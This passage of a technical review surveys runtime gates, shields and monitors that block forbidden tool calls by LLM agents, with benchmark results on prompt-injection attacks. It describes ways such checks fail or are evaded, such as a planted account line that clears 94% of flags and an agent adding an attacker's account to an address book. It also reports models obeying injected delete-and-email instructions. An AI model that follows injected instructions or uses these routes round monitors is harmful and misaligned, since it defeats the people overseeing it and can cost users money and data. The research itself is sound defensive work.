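LeanGuard, the gate that Sankar and colleagues built, has rules about the present ("this customer owns the order") and about the past ("the agent looked up this booking earlier"). It allows a call only if some permission covers it, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies and no necessary data is missing. It records each call before the tool runs, so an agent that gets no reply cannot issue the same refund twice. The theorem connects the running code to a separate definition of the rules in temporal logic, which can express statements about the order of events.

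The test of the gate used five Qwen models on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. Without the gate, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls in 1,390 episodes. With it they carried out none, which follows from the design because the gate's own rules define which calls are forbidden. Task success was 72.7% without the gate and 68.9% when the gate only refused forbidden calls. When the gate also told the agent which rule had failed, success was 70.9%, and the remaining difference from the agents without a gate could be due to chance.

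The gate reduced success on benign tasks much more on DTap, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. Benign success fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. The researchers had given the agents no permission to change anything, so tasks such as booking a trip were impossible. The telecoms area is a fairer test because its benign tasks rarely involve changes. Benign success there stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. In the attacks that still succeeded across all areas, the gate had allowed no call that changed anything. The harm came from what the agent wrote, such as a false statement of company policy.

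VeriGuard uses a program verifier called Nagini to show that the Python function's output satisfies the stated postconditions whenever the stated preconditions hold. During use, a language model still reads the agent's activity and fills in the function's arguments, such as the recipient of an email. A wrong argument can defeat the function even though it has been verified.

On Agent Security Bench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, VeriGuard cut attack success from 51.9% to zero and raised task success from 42.1% to 63.3%. These gains are hard to credit to the proof. A language model that judged each action directly, with no code to verify, also stopped every attack, but task success was only 40.2%. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added formal verification. The advantage in task success may come mostly from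 how VeriGuard intervenes. It blocks only the suspicious tool call and tells the agent which rule the call broke. When it instead blocked the agent's whole action without explanation, task success was 38.1%.

On a benchmark of access to hospital databases, VeriGuard classified every request correctly, compared with 98.7% for the best earlier system and 81.0% for hand-coded rules. On a similar test of web tasks, it scored between 95.1% and 97.2%, slightly below an earlier system's 98.4%.

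Mondl and colleagues compared their Cedar rules with a hand-coded gate for agents that handle medical records. The gate's makers had a written policy of 88 rules and had implemented 23 of them. The Cedar rules blocked 42 of 49 adversarial runs recorded with that gate in place, which suggests that the translation covered more of the policy. But the comparison does not count false blocks, and a gate that blocked every change to a record would have stopped 32 of the 49. On ordinary tasks, the Cedar rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs that tried to change a record. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation first. Even a careful agent would have failed if the recorded tasks gave it no chance to ask anyone.

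### A correct proof of the wrong rule

Suppose a company's handbook bars paying any supplier more than €500 a day without a signature. The translator reads this as a limit on single payments and writes a rule that denies any unsigned payment above €500. An engineer then proves in Lean that, whatever the agent does, the gate never allows an unsigned payment above €500. The proof is correct, but when a hijacked agent sends eight unsigned payments of €500 to one supplier in an afternoon, the gate allows all €4,000.

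Further proofs about the same rule would not reveal the mistake. If one model writes both the code and the conditions, as in VeriGuard, the same misreading may end up in both, and the code will then pass verification. Miculicich and colleagues accept that their guarantee depends on the user checking that the conditions express the original intention. The rule would also pass the automatic checks on the Cedar rules, since it is consistent and blocks some payments.

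A separately written property is more likely to expose the error. If a second person asks for a proof that no supplier receives more than €500 unsigned in a day, the attempt will fail because two payments of €300 are a counterexample. The seven properties in *Tether* can expose such errors because they describe what the policy is for and are much simpler than its 24 rules.

Something similar happened with LeanGuard, whose telecom rules left out a limit on the total extra data a customer could buy. A language model's review of the finished episodes revealed the gap. Rules that are too strict are less dangerous, but they can block calls the policy allows. Two of LeanGuard's rules were stricter than the written policy and accounted for 164 of the 1,702 calls that the gate stopped. The theorem about the gate's decisions is true in both cases.

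### Which policies a gate can enforce

Enforcing the daily limit correctly requires a running total for each supplier, which takes more memory than the mistranslated rule needed. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out in general what a gate can enforce when its predicates are always right. To enforce a policy in this sense, a gate must let no violation through and never block or change anything in a compliant sequence of actions.

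The policies that meet this standard are exactly the safety properties that the gate's memory can represent. The theorem excludes policies that no sequence satisfies. A safety property is a rule that an agent can only break at a definite point, after which no later action can undo the violation. The daily limit is a safety property because the agent breaks it as soon as it sends a payment that takes the day's total over the limit.

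The proof first shows that if a policy is a safety property, a gate can enforce it by tracking the history of actions and blocking an action only when it would complete a violation. This gate never interferes with a compliant sequence. If the policy is not a safety property, some endless sequence of actions violates it even though the agent could still have complied after any step. A gate that never interferes with compliant behaviour must allow every step in that sequence, and so allows the violation.

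"Every payment is eventually confirmed" is a policy of this kind. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate cannot determine whether a confirmation will follow. Blocking the payment might interrupt a sequence that would have complied, but allowing it sends money that the gate cannot recover. A mechanism that held the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the policy, but a gate in Ray's sense must allow or block the payment immediately. *Tether* does hold back a command's effects, but only until it allows or blocks that command, and it too is limited to safety properties.

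A company can often replace such a policy with a safety property. It could require confirmation before the payment, or forbid new payments while an earlier one is unconfirmed. Either rule will sometimes block an agent that would eventually have got its confirmation, and the second still allows one payment that nobody ever confirms.

A gate's memory also limits which rules it can enforce. Ray's gates have a fixed number of registers, which can hold values such as an account number, and a counter for each key, such as a supplier paired with a date. That is enough to enforce the daily limit. Dogwood's difficulty with long chains of copies seems to come from limited memory. Uploading the inventory breaks the rule at a definite point, but a fixed set of patterns over a log cannot represent "came from the inventory, through any number of copies".

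The theorem also assumes that the predicates are evaluated correctly. Ray gives separate statistical results for predicates that need a fallible judge, such as whether an email contains personal data.

### Whether a rule can ever fire

Some mistakes disable a rule completely. For example, a rule that denies payments "above €500 and below €50" will never block anything. The automatic checks on the Cedar rules look for this kind of mistake, and a similar check would be useful for every policy language.

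Ray proves that this is impossible once the language is rich enough. Two counters that the rules can raise, lower and test for zero are sufficient. Computer scientists have long known that a machine with two such counters can simulate any program. Someone could therefore write a rule set that simulates a program and fires only if the program stops. A checker that could always determine whether a rule set can fire would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The gate would still work, since applying the rules to the next action is easy, but its owner could not rely on an automatic check to find every dead rule in advance.

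Spending caps and revoked permissions avoid the problem because their counters only go up and the rules compare them only with fixed numbers. Under a cap of €500, every total above €500 has the same consequences, so the checker has only finitely many cases to consider. All suppliers follow the same rule, so checking one is enough. Ray shows that for policies like these, the question is in PSPACE, which means that the memory a checker needs grows at most polynomially with the size of the rules, though the check may still take a very long time.

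Letting rules compare two running totals, as in "payments to a supplier may not exceed its invoices", can take a policy outside this class, because counters that only go up can then become as powerful as counters that also go down. For richer policies, an engineer can still search for a proof or a counterexample, as *Tether* does with a language model, but the search has a budget and may find neither.

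### Rules about the past need a reliable record

"No deletion without an earlier approval" is a safety property, and monitors that check such rules existed before language-model agents. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested how well such monitors would detect attacks on agents. They replayed recorded runs from existing benchmarks through MonPoly, a monitor for a temporal logic that can also refer to data and elapsed time. They wrote five general rules, each requiring earlier approval for one class of action, such as deleting something, paying someone or sending data out.

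The rules flagged 347 of 483 attack sequences (71.8%) in STAC, a benchmark of attacks that unfold over several steps. Two other monitors, one with a formally verified core, flagged the same 347. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o, but also flagged 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3%). At these rates, if 1 run in 100 contained an attack, only about 1 flag in 42 would be correct.

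This is mostly due to the recordings. An AgentDojo run contains only one user message, at the beginning, so the user can never approve an action. The condition about earlier approval therefore always fails, and the rule flags every risky type of action, which a list of keywords could do as well. In the banking tasks, where legitimate work also consists of moving money, the five rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of benign runs. Approvals are not hard to record in principle. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires confirmation, Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of runs.

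Rules did better when they used history that the recordings contained. For bank transfers, a rule about the payee replaced the approval rule. It flags a transfer unless the account appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in the account data. An attacker's account number usually appears only in the text of an injected message. The payee rule nearly halved the flags on benign runs but missed a few more attacks. The single-model test had only 25 benign runs, but the reduction also appeared across 700 benign runs with many models.

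The new rule was easy to bypass because it accepted anything in the record that looked like account data. When Kekatos and colleagues added one line to each flagged run, naming the attacker's account in the right format, the rule cleared 94% of the flagged transfers. They then changed it to accept a payee only if one of the agent's lookups had returned the account number.

| A transfer raises a flag if | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged | Flags that a planted line removes |
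|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody approved it | 79.2% | 44.0% | Not applicable |
| The payee is not in earlier account data | 70.0% | 24.0% | 94% |
| No lookup by the agent returned the payee | 70.0% | 24.0% | 0% |

The last two rules give identical results on the original recordings, so a test without an attacker who knows the rule would have shown no difference between them.

The monitor also depends on someone sorting tools into the right classes. An early version treated tools with "ack" in their names as approvals, which wrongly included unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. After the researchers corrected this and a similar error, detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%. A formal proof of the monitor would not have revealed either error, because both were in the data the monitor received.

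All of these figures describe flags on finished recordings, so they do not show whether an agent would have tried another route after a refusal. The improved payee rule also accepts whatever a lookup returns, so an agent that can edit the address book could still get around it.

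## A filter built from a few yes-or-no facts and ordinary logs

To get around the improved payee rule, the agent must add the attacker's account to the address book and then pay it. A gate could prevent this by forbidding the edit, but only if it accounts for where each action might lead. A shield is a gate that does this with a table. Engineers choose a few predicates, which are yes-or-no facts about the task, and each combination of answers is an abstract state. For each abstract state, the table lists the actions the agent may take.

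In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) compute such a table from an agent's ordinary logs, along with an upper limit on the probability of irreversible harm during an episode. This limit holds whichever language model is running. The method's weak point is the choice of predicates, the yes-or-no facts it relies on, because logs can show that a set of predicates is inadequate but can't prove that it is adequate.

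### Shields before language models

Shields come from reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The software may try dangerous actions to find out what they do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed computing in advance which actions to forbid. The method treats safety as a game against the environment. It starts from the unsafe states and marks every state from which the environment could force the agent into one of them. It then repeats this step from the newly marked states until there are no more to add. The shield permits only actions that cannot lead to a marked state. It must therefore intervene before the danger is immediate, just as a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge.

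The guarantee holds however the learner works, provided that a simplified model of the environment allows for everything the real environment might do. In their review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) stress that a shield cannot prevent a danger that its model leaves out.

Shields that rule out all risk often forbid too much, because many useful actions carry some tiny risk. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) introduced shields for settings with uncertain outcomes. These shields can tolerate a small probability of harm, but small risks add up over an episode. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, the limit on the probability of harm is 10% over four steps, and a risky action does harm 10% of the time. Taking that action once reaches the limit. If a shield judges each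 step separately and permits the action all four times, the total risk reaches 34%.

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out that a common design has this flaw. They also prove that no shield can keep the risk within a budget without ever interfering with a safe agent. In their example, chance puts the agent in one of two situations, each offering an action that leads to certain harm. With a budget of 50%, an agent that would take the harmful action in only one situation is safe, but an agent that would take it in both is not. The shield observes only the situation that occurred, so it cannot distinguish these agents and must sometimes block a safe one.

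Most shields also require someone to know the probability of each outcome in advance. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate these probabilities from samples and guard against every value the samples leave plausible. They found that shields that treat the estimates as exact can violate the safety limit. Their shield allows every controller that is safe under the worst plausible values. It can do this because the agent declares, before each step, how it would divide its remaining risk among the possible next states. According to Baheri and Wei, the method draws a set number of samples for each state and action from a simulator. A company with an office assistant is more likely to have logs, which contain whatever the assistant happened to do.

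### What the shield assumes

The natural state of a language-model agent is its whole transcript, which can grow without limit. Baheri and Wei replace the transcript with yes-or-no answers to the chosen predicates. For the payments assistant, these predicates might be "the supplier has confirmed the account", "the agent has edited the address book" and "an unauthorised payment has gone out". Three predicates give eight abstract states, one for each combination of answers.

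They also sort tool calls into a finite list of types. This loses information because, as Ray emphasises, real actions carry unbounded data. An account number, for example, has too many possible values for a small table. Any detail that affects safety must therefore appear either in the action's type, such as "pay an unlisted account", or in a predicate. One action, HALT, hands control to a human and ends the episode.

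The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- **The Markov assumption.** Once the abstract state and the action are fixed, nothing else in the transcript changes the probabilities of the next abstract state.
- **Irreversibility.** An agent that has reached an unsafe state stays there.
- **Safe stopping.** HALT is always available and safe, unless harm has already occurred.
- **Independence from the controller.** The environment responds to a call in the same way whichever model made it.

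The third assumption fails if a halt would leave customer records deleted but not yet copied. Engineers could count that halfway point as unsafe, and the shield would then guard against the agent reaching it.

Engineers must also list the abstract states that each action could lead to, but they do not need to know how likely each state is. The guarantee no longer holds if a list omits a possible state, whereas including an unnecessary one only loosens the limit.

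A controller is whatever proposes the actions. It may read the entire transcript, choose at random or change its behaviour over time. The shield restricts only the calls that take effect. When the controller proposes a forbidden call, the software can end the episode or refuse the call and request another.

### How far the logs can be wrong

Baheri and Wei call each pair of an abstract state and an action a row. For each row, the logs record what happened next. The simplest estimate of an outcome's probability is its observed frequency. Ordinary formulas for sampling error assume a sample size fixed in advance, but the number of records may depend on the outcomes. For example, if a manager suspends the assistant after its first failed payment, the log always ends with a failure.

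Baheri and Wei therefore choose a sample size n for each row before anyone looks at the logs, and use only the first n outcomes. Whether a visit counts is then settled before its outcome occurs, which is enough to keep the error formula valid. If a row has fewer than n records, they treat every combination of probabilities for its listed outcomes as possible. This includes the possibility that a call absent from the logs always leads to its worst listed outcome.

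For the other rows, the true probabilities should lie within a distance β of the observed frequencies:

β = √( (2/n) × ln( (2ᵏ − 2) × R / δ ) ).

Here k is the number of possible next states, R is the number of rows, and δ is the accepted chance that at least one row's true probabilities lie outside its limit. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and observed probabilities. The factor 2ᵏ − 2 is the number of groups of outcomes whose combined frequency might be wrong. Multiplying by R applies the union bound, so the limits hold for all rows at once.

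With two possible successors, 100 rows, 95% confidence and 1,000 samples, the number inside the logarithm is 2 × 100 / 0.05 = 4,000. Its natural logarithm is 8.29, so β = √(0.002 × 8.29), or about 0.13. With only two outcomes, raising the probability of one lowers the other by the same amount, so each may be wrong by up to half of β, which is 6.4 percentage points.

This is a wide margin for rare harms. If none of the 1,000 calls did harm, the formula still gives an upper limit of 6.4% on the true rate. An exact binomial limit with the same overall confidence would be 0.76%, because it makes better use of a record without failures. The difference grows as the target gets stricter. Keeping the risk of a ten-step episode below 1 in 10,000 requires a limit of about 1 in 100,000 per step. For a row with no recorded harm, that would take about 760,000 samples under the exact limit and about 41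 billion under the formula. In practice, a very low certificate from this method must come from knowing that an action cannot lead to harm at all.

### The worst controller in the worst plausible environment

Baheri and Wei then calculate the risk backwards from the end of the episode, using a method called robust value iteration. Let V̄ₖ(s) be the upper limit on the probability of harm when the agent is in state s and can still take k actions. With no actions left, the limit is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 everywhere else. For every other state, each further step uses

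V̄ₖ(s) = max over permitted actions a of [ max over plausible q of Σ q(s′) × V̄ₖ₋₁(s′) ],

where q is a set of probabilities for the next state s′. The inner maximum finds the worst environment that the logs cannot rule out. It does so by moving up to β/2 of probability from the safest next states to the most dangerous. The outer maximum finds the most dangerous action that the shield permits.

Suppose the payments assistant has confirmed an account, and 10 of the first 1,000 logged payments from that state caused harm. The estimated risk is 1%, and moving 6.4 percentage points of probability to the harmful outcome raises it to 7.4%. HALT has no risk, so with one action left the limit is 7.4%.

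Suppose the agent has two actions left and has not yet confirmed the account. The shield permits only a lookup or HALT. In the logs, lookups confirmed the account half the time. The worst plausible rate is 56.4%, and the agent then faces the 7.4% risk from a payment, so the limit is 56.4% × 7.4%, or 4.2%. If the account is already confirmed, the agent could use both actions to pay, and the limit is 7.4% + 92.6% × 7.4%, or 14.3%. Over ten payments the limit would reach 54%, although the risk would be only 9.6% if the true rate were 1% per payment. Engineers could reduce the limit by collecting more logs or by adding a predicate that lets the shield stop repeated payments.

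The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the logs,

P(harm within k steps) ≤ V*ₖ(s) ≤ V̄ₖ(s)

for every state s, every k up to the horizon T and every controller behind the shield. V* is the worst risk that any controller could cause under the true probabilities. The first inequality holds because a controller can do no worse than take the most dangerous permitted action at every step. Under the Markov assumption, remembering more of the transcript gives it no extra power to do harm. The second holds because the true environment is among the plausible ones, unless the logs were unrepresentative.

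The certificate therefore contains two separate probabilities. A company might have 95% confidence that the risk is at most 5% per episode. In the other 5% of cases, the limit could be wrong for every episode that the shield handles. Even when the limit is right, five episodes in a hundred could be harmful.

A new model can replace the old one because the calculation does not depend on how the model chooses its calls. The logs only measure what the tools do after a call, and the maximum covers whichever calls the next model proposes. The guarantee covers every controller, including a model controlled by an injected email, so nobody has to estimate how often such attacks succeed. Baheri and Wei point out that earlier shields also cover every controller. They add a way to get the guarantee from passively collected logs. Any change to the tools, permissions, predicates or definition of harm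 requires a new certificate.

The theorem applies to any table of permitted actions, including one that allows only HALT and has a limit of zero. To find a more useful table, Baheri and Wei start by permitting everything and then forbid one action in one state at a time. They choose the removal that lowers the risk most for the least loss to the task, and they measure that loss by how often a competent agent uses the action. Where they can, they keep the goal reachable. They do not claim that the result is the least restrictive table. The confidence limits hold for every table at once, so Baheri and Wei can use the same logs to choose the table and certify it.

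### Tests on a grid and a small file system

Baheri and Wei's simplest test was a grid of 49 cells, each an abstract state, with a block of nine unsafe cells in the middle. The agent had 16 moves to travel between opposite corners, 16% of moves slipped, and the risk budget was 10%. Baheri and Wei knew the true probabilities, so they could compare each certificate with the real worst-case risk.

They drew 100 independent datasets at each of two sizes and built a new shield from each one.

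| Logged episodes per dataset | Average certificate | Average true worst-case risk | Datasets in which the certificate and the budget both held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 7.6% | 0.2% | 100 of 100 |
| 12,000 | 7.4% | 0.8% | 100 of 100 |

The true risk rose with more data because tighter limits let the shield permit more. By the rule of three, 100 successes with no failures are compatible with certificates failing up to about 3% of the time, which is within the promised 5%.

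The certificates were, on average, about 9 to 38 times higher than the true risk, and this caution restricted what the agent could do. One shield built from 12,000 episodes forbade 50.5% of the available state-action pairs. It would have forbidden 25.5% if the method could have used every sample instead of discarding the surplus. More data lowered the certificate for a fixed shield, from 18.9% with 3,000 episodes to 2.3% with 120,000.

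The second test used a simulated file system with six calls: read, change permissions, write, delete, send and HALT. Four predicates recorded whether the agent was in the protected directory, could write, had confirmation and had already issued a destructive call. The task was to make an authorised change to a production file after obtaining confirmation.

The agent could cause harm in two ways. It could gain write permission in production before it had confirmation and then write or delete something there, or it could delete something elsewhere and then send data out. Baheri and Wei logged 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that did neither, so the logs contained no examples of harm. They then built five shields from these logs with a budget of 5% over ten calls, and repeated the comparison with 200 random seeds.

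| Shield | Certified risk | Risk with an adversarial controller | State-action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, which treats the estimates as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certificate for the logging agent only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids pairs logged fewer than 10 times | None | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian, with 95% credible limits | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The plug-in shield gave the hazards a probability of zero because the scripted agent had never triggered them, and an adversary then caused harm on every seed. Forbidding everything rare was safe, but it also blocked many harmless calls. Baheri and Wei's shield blocks an unfamiliar call only if its listed outcomes could lead to harm, so it forbade only about 4 of the 96 pairs. A competent agent completed the task 99% of the time with any of the five shields.

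Their zero certificate probably has little to do with the sample counts. With 4,000 samples per row, a permitted call that could do harm directly would add about three percentage points to the limit. The certificate rounds to zero, which suggests that the lists of possible outcomes left almost no way to reach harm once the shield had blocked the first step of each route. The wide margins from the grid test are a better guide for hazards that a table can't cut off so completely.

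### Seven controllers behind one shield

Baheri and Wei then tested language models with the shield they had built from the scripted agent's logs, without recomputing it. They used three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024, each at two randomness settings. Including the scripted agent, there were seven controllers, and each ran 150 episodes. In 39 of the 150, the first file the agent read contained an instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The software blocked forbidden calls and prompted the agent again, and it halted the episode after four blocked calls in a row.

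None of the 1,050 episodes with the shield ended in harm. The table covers the five controllers for which Baheri and Wei report full results.

| Controller | Harm without shield | Harm with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, no randomness | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, no randomness | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
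| Qwen2.5-7B, no randomness | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with randomness | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

Without the shield, the largest model caused harm only when attacked. With random sampling turned off, it followed the injected instruction in 31 of 39 attacked episodes. The shield stopped those attacks by blocking the deletion. The 3B model tended to change permissions before it had confirmation. When the software rejected that call and prompted the model again, it often obtained the confirmation, so its success rate rose. The smallest model always started with the forbidden permission change and never completed the task.

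With no harm recorded, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm is 2% for each controller and 0.29% for their average. These limits treat the episodes as independent, although every attack used the same scheme. The setting was also much simpler than a real agent's. The models replied with only the name of a tool, so they could not hide a deletion inside a script, as an agent with a terminal could. A more capable model would have had the same six choices in this sandbox, but in a real deployment it might find a harmful action that the engineers had put in the wrong category.

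### When the facts leave something out

Suppose the engineers had left out the predicate about editing the address book. In the old logs, payments to listed accounts always went to real suppliers. A new or hijacked model adds the attacker's account to the address book and pays it. The shield would classify this payment under the same abstract state and action as the earlier ones, even though the outcome is different. The certificate would therefore be wrong, even with no mistake in the statistics.

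This failure of the Markov assumption also limits the claim that a certificate still holds after the model changes. The logs contain only the kinds of history that the old model produced. That matters only if the predicates are incomplete, because a different model can then reach the same abstract state by a route that makes the next action more dangerous.

Baheri and Wei test the assumption by checking whether the previous abstract state helps to predict the next one once the current state and action are known. If the assumption holds, it should not help. With the complete predicate sets, they found no violations in 160 testable rows for the grid or 15 for the file system. When they deleted the confirmation predicate, 4 of 7 testable rows failed.

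Passing the test is weak evidence that the predicates are complete. The test covers only rows with enough data, and it cannot detect something that happened several steps earlier if the previous state carries no trace of it. Looking further back requires much more data. When Baheri and Wei also took the previous action into account, only 2 of the 7 rows failed, and no row on the grid had enough records to test. Engineers who add a predicate after a failed test need separate logs for the certificate, because the theorem does not cover predicates chosen from the same data.

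A small violation raises the theorem's limit on harm by at most Tη/2, where η is the largest distance, measured like β, between the outcome probabilities of two histories with the same abstract state. In the file system, the largest measured difference was 0.08, which over ten steps would add as much as 40 percentage points to a budget of 5%. Chance alone could produce a difference that large, so the true η may be zero. But keeping the increase to one percentage point would require an η of at most 0.002, and by the formula for β, measuring probabilities that finely would take about 4 million samples per row.

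The actual increase can be smaller. If no sequence of listed outcomes leads to harm, changing their probabilities does not make harm possible. But an engineer who overlooked the address book would probably have omitted harm from the outcomes listed for "pay a listed account", and the theorem does not account for missing outcomes.

Like Ray's theorem on enforcement, the certificate assumes that software evaluates every predicate correctly. This assumption is reasonable for "this directory is protected" but not for a fact that a fallible judge must determine.

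### Predicting what one agent will do

ProbGuard, first released as Pro2Guard in 2025, also reduces an agent's activity to yes-or-no facts and learns from logs. But it learns how likely one particular agent is to move from each abstract state to the next. The result is a Markov chain, a table of transition probabilities with no separate record of the agent's choices. As the agent runs, a program called a probabilistic model checker uses its current state to calculate the chance that it will stay safe. ProbGuard intervenes if that chance falls below a threshold.

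In a household example, the agent is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The chain gives it an 86% chance of staying safe, below the 90% threshold, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt. The agent may ignore the warning, but a stricter mode ends the task instead.

The statistical guarantee is that, with enough recorded runs, the predicted probability of staying safe is within ε of the true probability, with confidence 1 − δ. For an error of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, the developers calculate that the property they check needs between 185 and 1,016 runs. A stronger guarantee that covers a wider class of properties needs 530 to about 100,000 runs for the household tasks, and an impractical number for driving. The developers used 30 runs per task or scenario in their experiments, so the guarantee does not apply to the monitors they tested.

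Those monitors still reduced harm. The household agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Response | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the chance of staying safe is below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if it is below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn if it is below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping early prevented nearly all the harm but also kept most tasks from being completed. Warnings kept about 80% of the original completion rate and prevented about two thirds of the unsafe outcomes. In simulated driving, ProbGuard predicted violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead at a threshold of 30%, with no false alarms on a small set of safe runs. At 70%, it predicted them up to 38.7 seconds ahead but raised a false alarm on every safe run.

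The learned chain may not survive a change of agent because each of its probabilities mixes two things:

P(next state s′ | state s) = Σ P(agent chooses a in s) × P(s′ | s, a), summed over the actions a.

Suppose a payment to an unlisted account always does harm, and the old model proposes one on 1% of its visits to a certain state. The chain records a 1% risk. If a new model, or the old one after a prompt injection, proposes such a payment half the time, the risk is 50%, but the chain still records 1%. Baheri and Wei's certificate for the logging agent alone failed in the file-system test for the same reason. Their recursion uses the maximum over the agent's choices instead of the average, so its limit would not change. ProbGuard's own warnings can also make the chain inaccurate, because they change the behaviour it describes.

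A model of one agent is more useful where almost any action could be dangerous if the wrong agent took it. On a busy road, a driver could deliberately crash from nearly any state, so a shield that covered every possible driver would forbid most driving. ProbGuard can permit actions that are safe for the driver it has observed. In the file system, by contrast, a worst-case shield could prevent harm by forbidding about 4 of 96 state-action pairs, none of which the competent agent needed.

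## Judging meaning with a fallible model and a calibrated threshold

The gates and shields described so far rely on facts that ordinary code can look up. Suppose the company also forbids the assistant to email private data to anyone outside an approved list. Code can check the recipient, but not whether the message contains private data. A phone number, for example, might belong to a customer or to the company's front desk. The gate therefore needs a judge, usually another language model, which will sometimes be wrong.

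In Ray's experiments, a judge scores each proposed action from 0 (clearly compliant) to 100 (clearly violating), and the gate blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. Nobody can prove that the judge is right, but engineers can set the threshold to keep the average miss rate below a target if they have enough labelled violations and future violations resemble them.

### The best possible trade-off

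A lower threshold catches more violations but also blocks more legitimate emails. Suppose a judge gives only three scores.

| Score | Share of violating emails | Share of compliant emails |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 5% |
| Medium | 30% | 15% |
| Low | 10% | 80% |

A gate that blocks only high-scoring emails misses 40% of violations and falsely blocks 5% of compliant emails. If it also blocks medium-scoring emails, it misses 10% and falsely blocks 20%. If it blocks high-scoring emails and a random half of the medium-scoring ones, it misses 25% and falsely blocks 12.5%.

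No other rule based on these scores does better. Catching one more percentage point of the violations adds 0.08 percentage points of false blocks among high scores, 0.5 among medium scores and 8 among low scores. Blocking high scores first, then medium, then low therefore gives the fewest false blocks for any miss rate. Statisticians call this result the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Ray applies it to gates and calls the curve of the lowest false-block rate for each miss rate a frontier.

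A second prompt, a vote or an extra rule cannot beat the frontier if it uses only the information in the score. Any such addition still assigns each score a probability of blocking, and the lemma covers every possible assignment. Improvement requires information that the score leaves out, such as the email itself or the conversation that led to it.

Ray tested how much it helps a judge to know the source of an instruction. Each of 123 pairs contained the same action twice, once prompted by an instruction from the user and once by an instruction in a tool's output, which an attacker could have written. A judge that saw only the action could do no better than chance. With the source included, a judge with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised version as riskier in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. The figure was 56.1% for a judge with 3 billion parameters and 50% for one with half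 a billion.

More context can make a particular judge worse, because the frontier describes the best use of the information and a real judge may use it badly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier that reviews a coding agent's commands became worse at catching unauthorised actions when it also read the agent's messages and the results of tool calls.

### Setting the threshold from labelled violations

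The frontier shows which trade-offs are possible, but engineers must choose a threshold using only a sample. Conformal risk control lets them do this with a guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) for any bounded measure of error that never rises as a system becomes more cautious. The miss rate qualifies because lowering the threshold never turns a caught violation into a missed one.

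The engineers collect n violating actions, have the judge score them, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a target miss rate a, they calculate

k = (n + 1) × a, rounded down,

and set the threshold at the k-th lowest score. The gate then blocks every action that scores at least this much.

The proof depends on exchangeability, the assumption that calibration and deployment cases could be swapped without changing their joint distribution. Here the assumption applies only to violations. Place the score of a new violation among the n calibration scores. All n + 1 positions are equally likely, and the gate misses the new violation only if it takes one of the k lowest. Therefore

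P(miss) ≤ k / (n + 1) ≤ a.

Ties can only reduce the chance of a miss. With 99 violations and a target of 5%, k is 5, so the gate misses up to four of the calibration examples. The method in effect adds one imaginary miss to the record, which gives a miss rate of (4 + 1) / (99 + 1), or 5%.

The guarantee holds regardless of how good the judge is, though a poor judge causes more false blocks. But the measure of error must never rise as the gate becomes more cautious. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the true risk can exceed the target by almost any amount. A measure that also counted harm from blocking would violate the condition. An example of such harm is a task stopped after customer records have been deleted but before they have been copied.

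### What the guarantee averages over

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the probability in the theorem covers two random draws, the calibration set and the new violation. A company, however, draws one calibration set and then uses the resulting gate for months. If the 99 scores are independent and have no ties, about 44% of gates calibrated this way will have a true miss rate above 5%, and nearly one in ten will have a rate above 8%. The remaining 56% or so do better than the 5% target, and the average over all gates is 5%.

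A company can ask for a guarantee that holds for all but a small share of calibration sets, rather than only on average across them. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. The stricter guarantee requires a more cautious threshold and usually more data. For a 5% miss rate, the average guarantee needs at least 19 violations, while the stricter one at 95% confidence needs 59, the same as the number of clean trials needed to show a 5% bound.

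The guarantee also averages over kinds of violation. A gate with a 5% miss rate could catch nearly every leaked phone number and miss every leaked medical record, if medical records are a small part of the sample.

### How many violations a target needs

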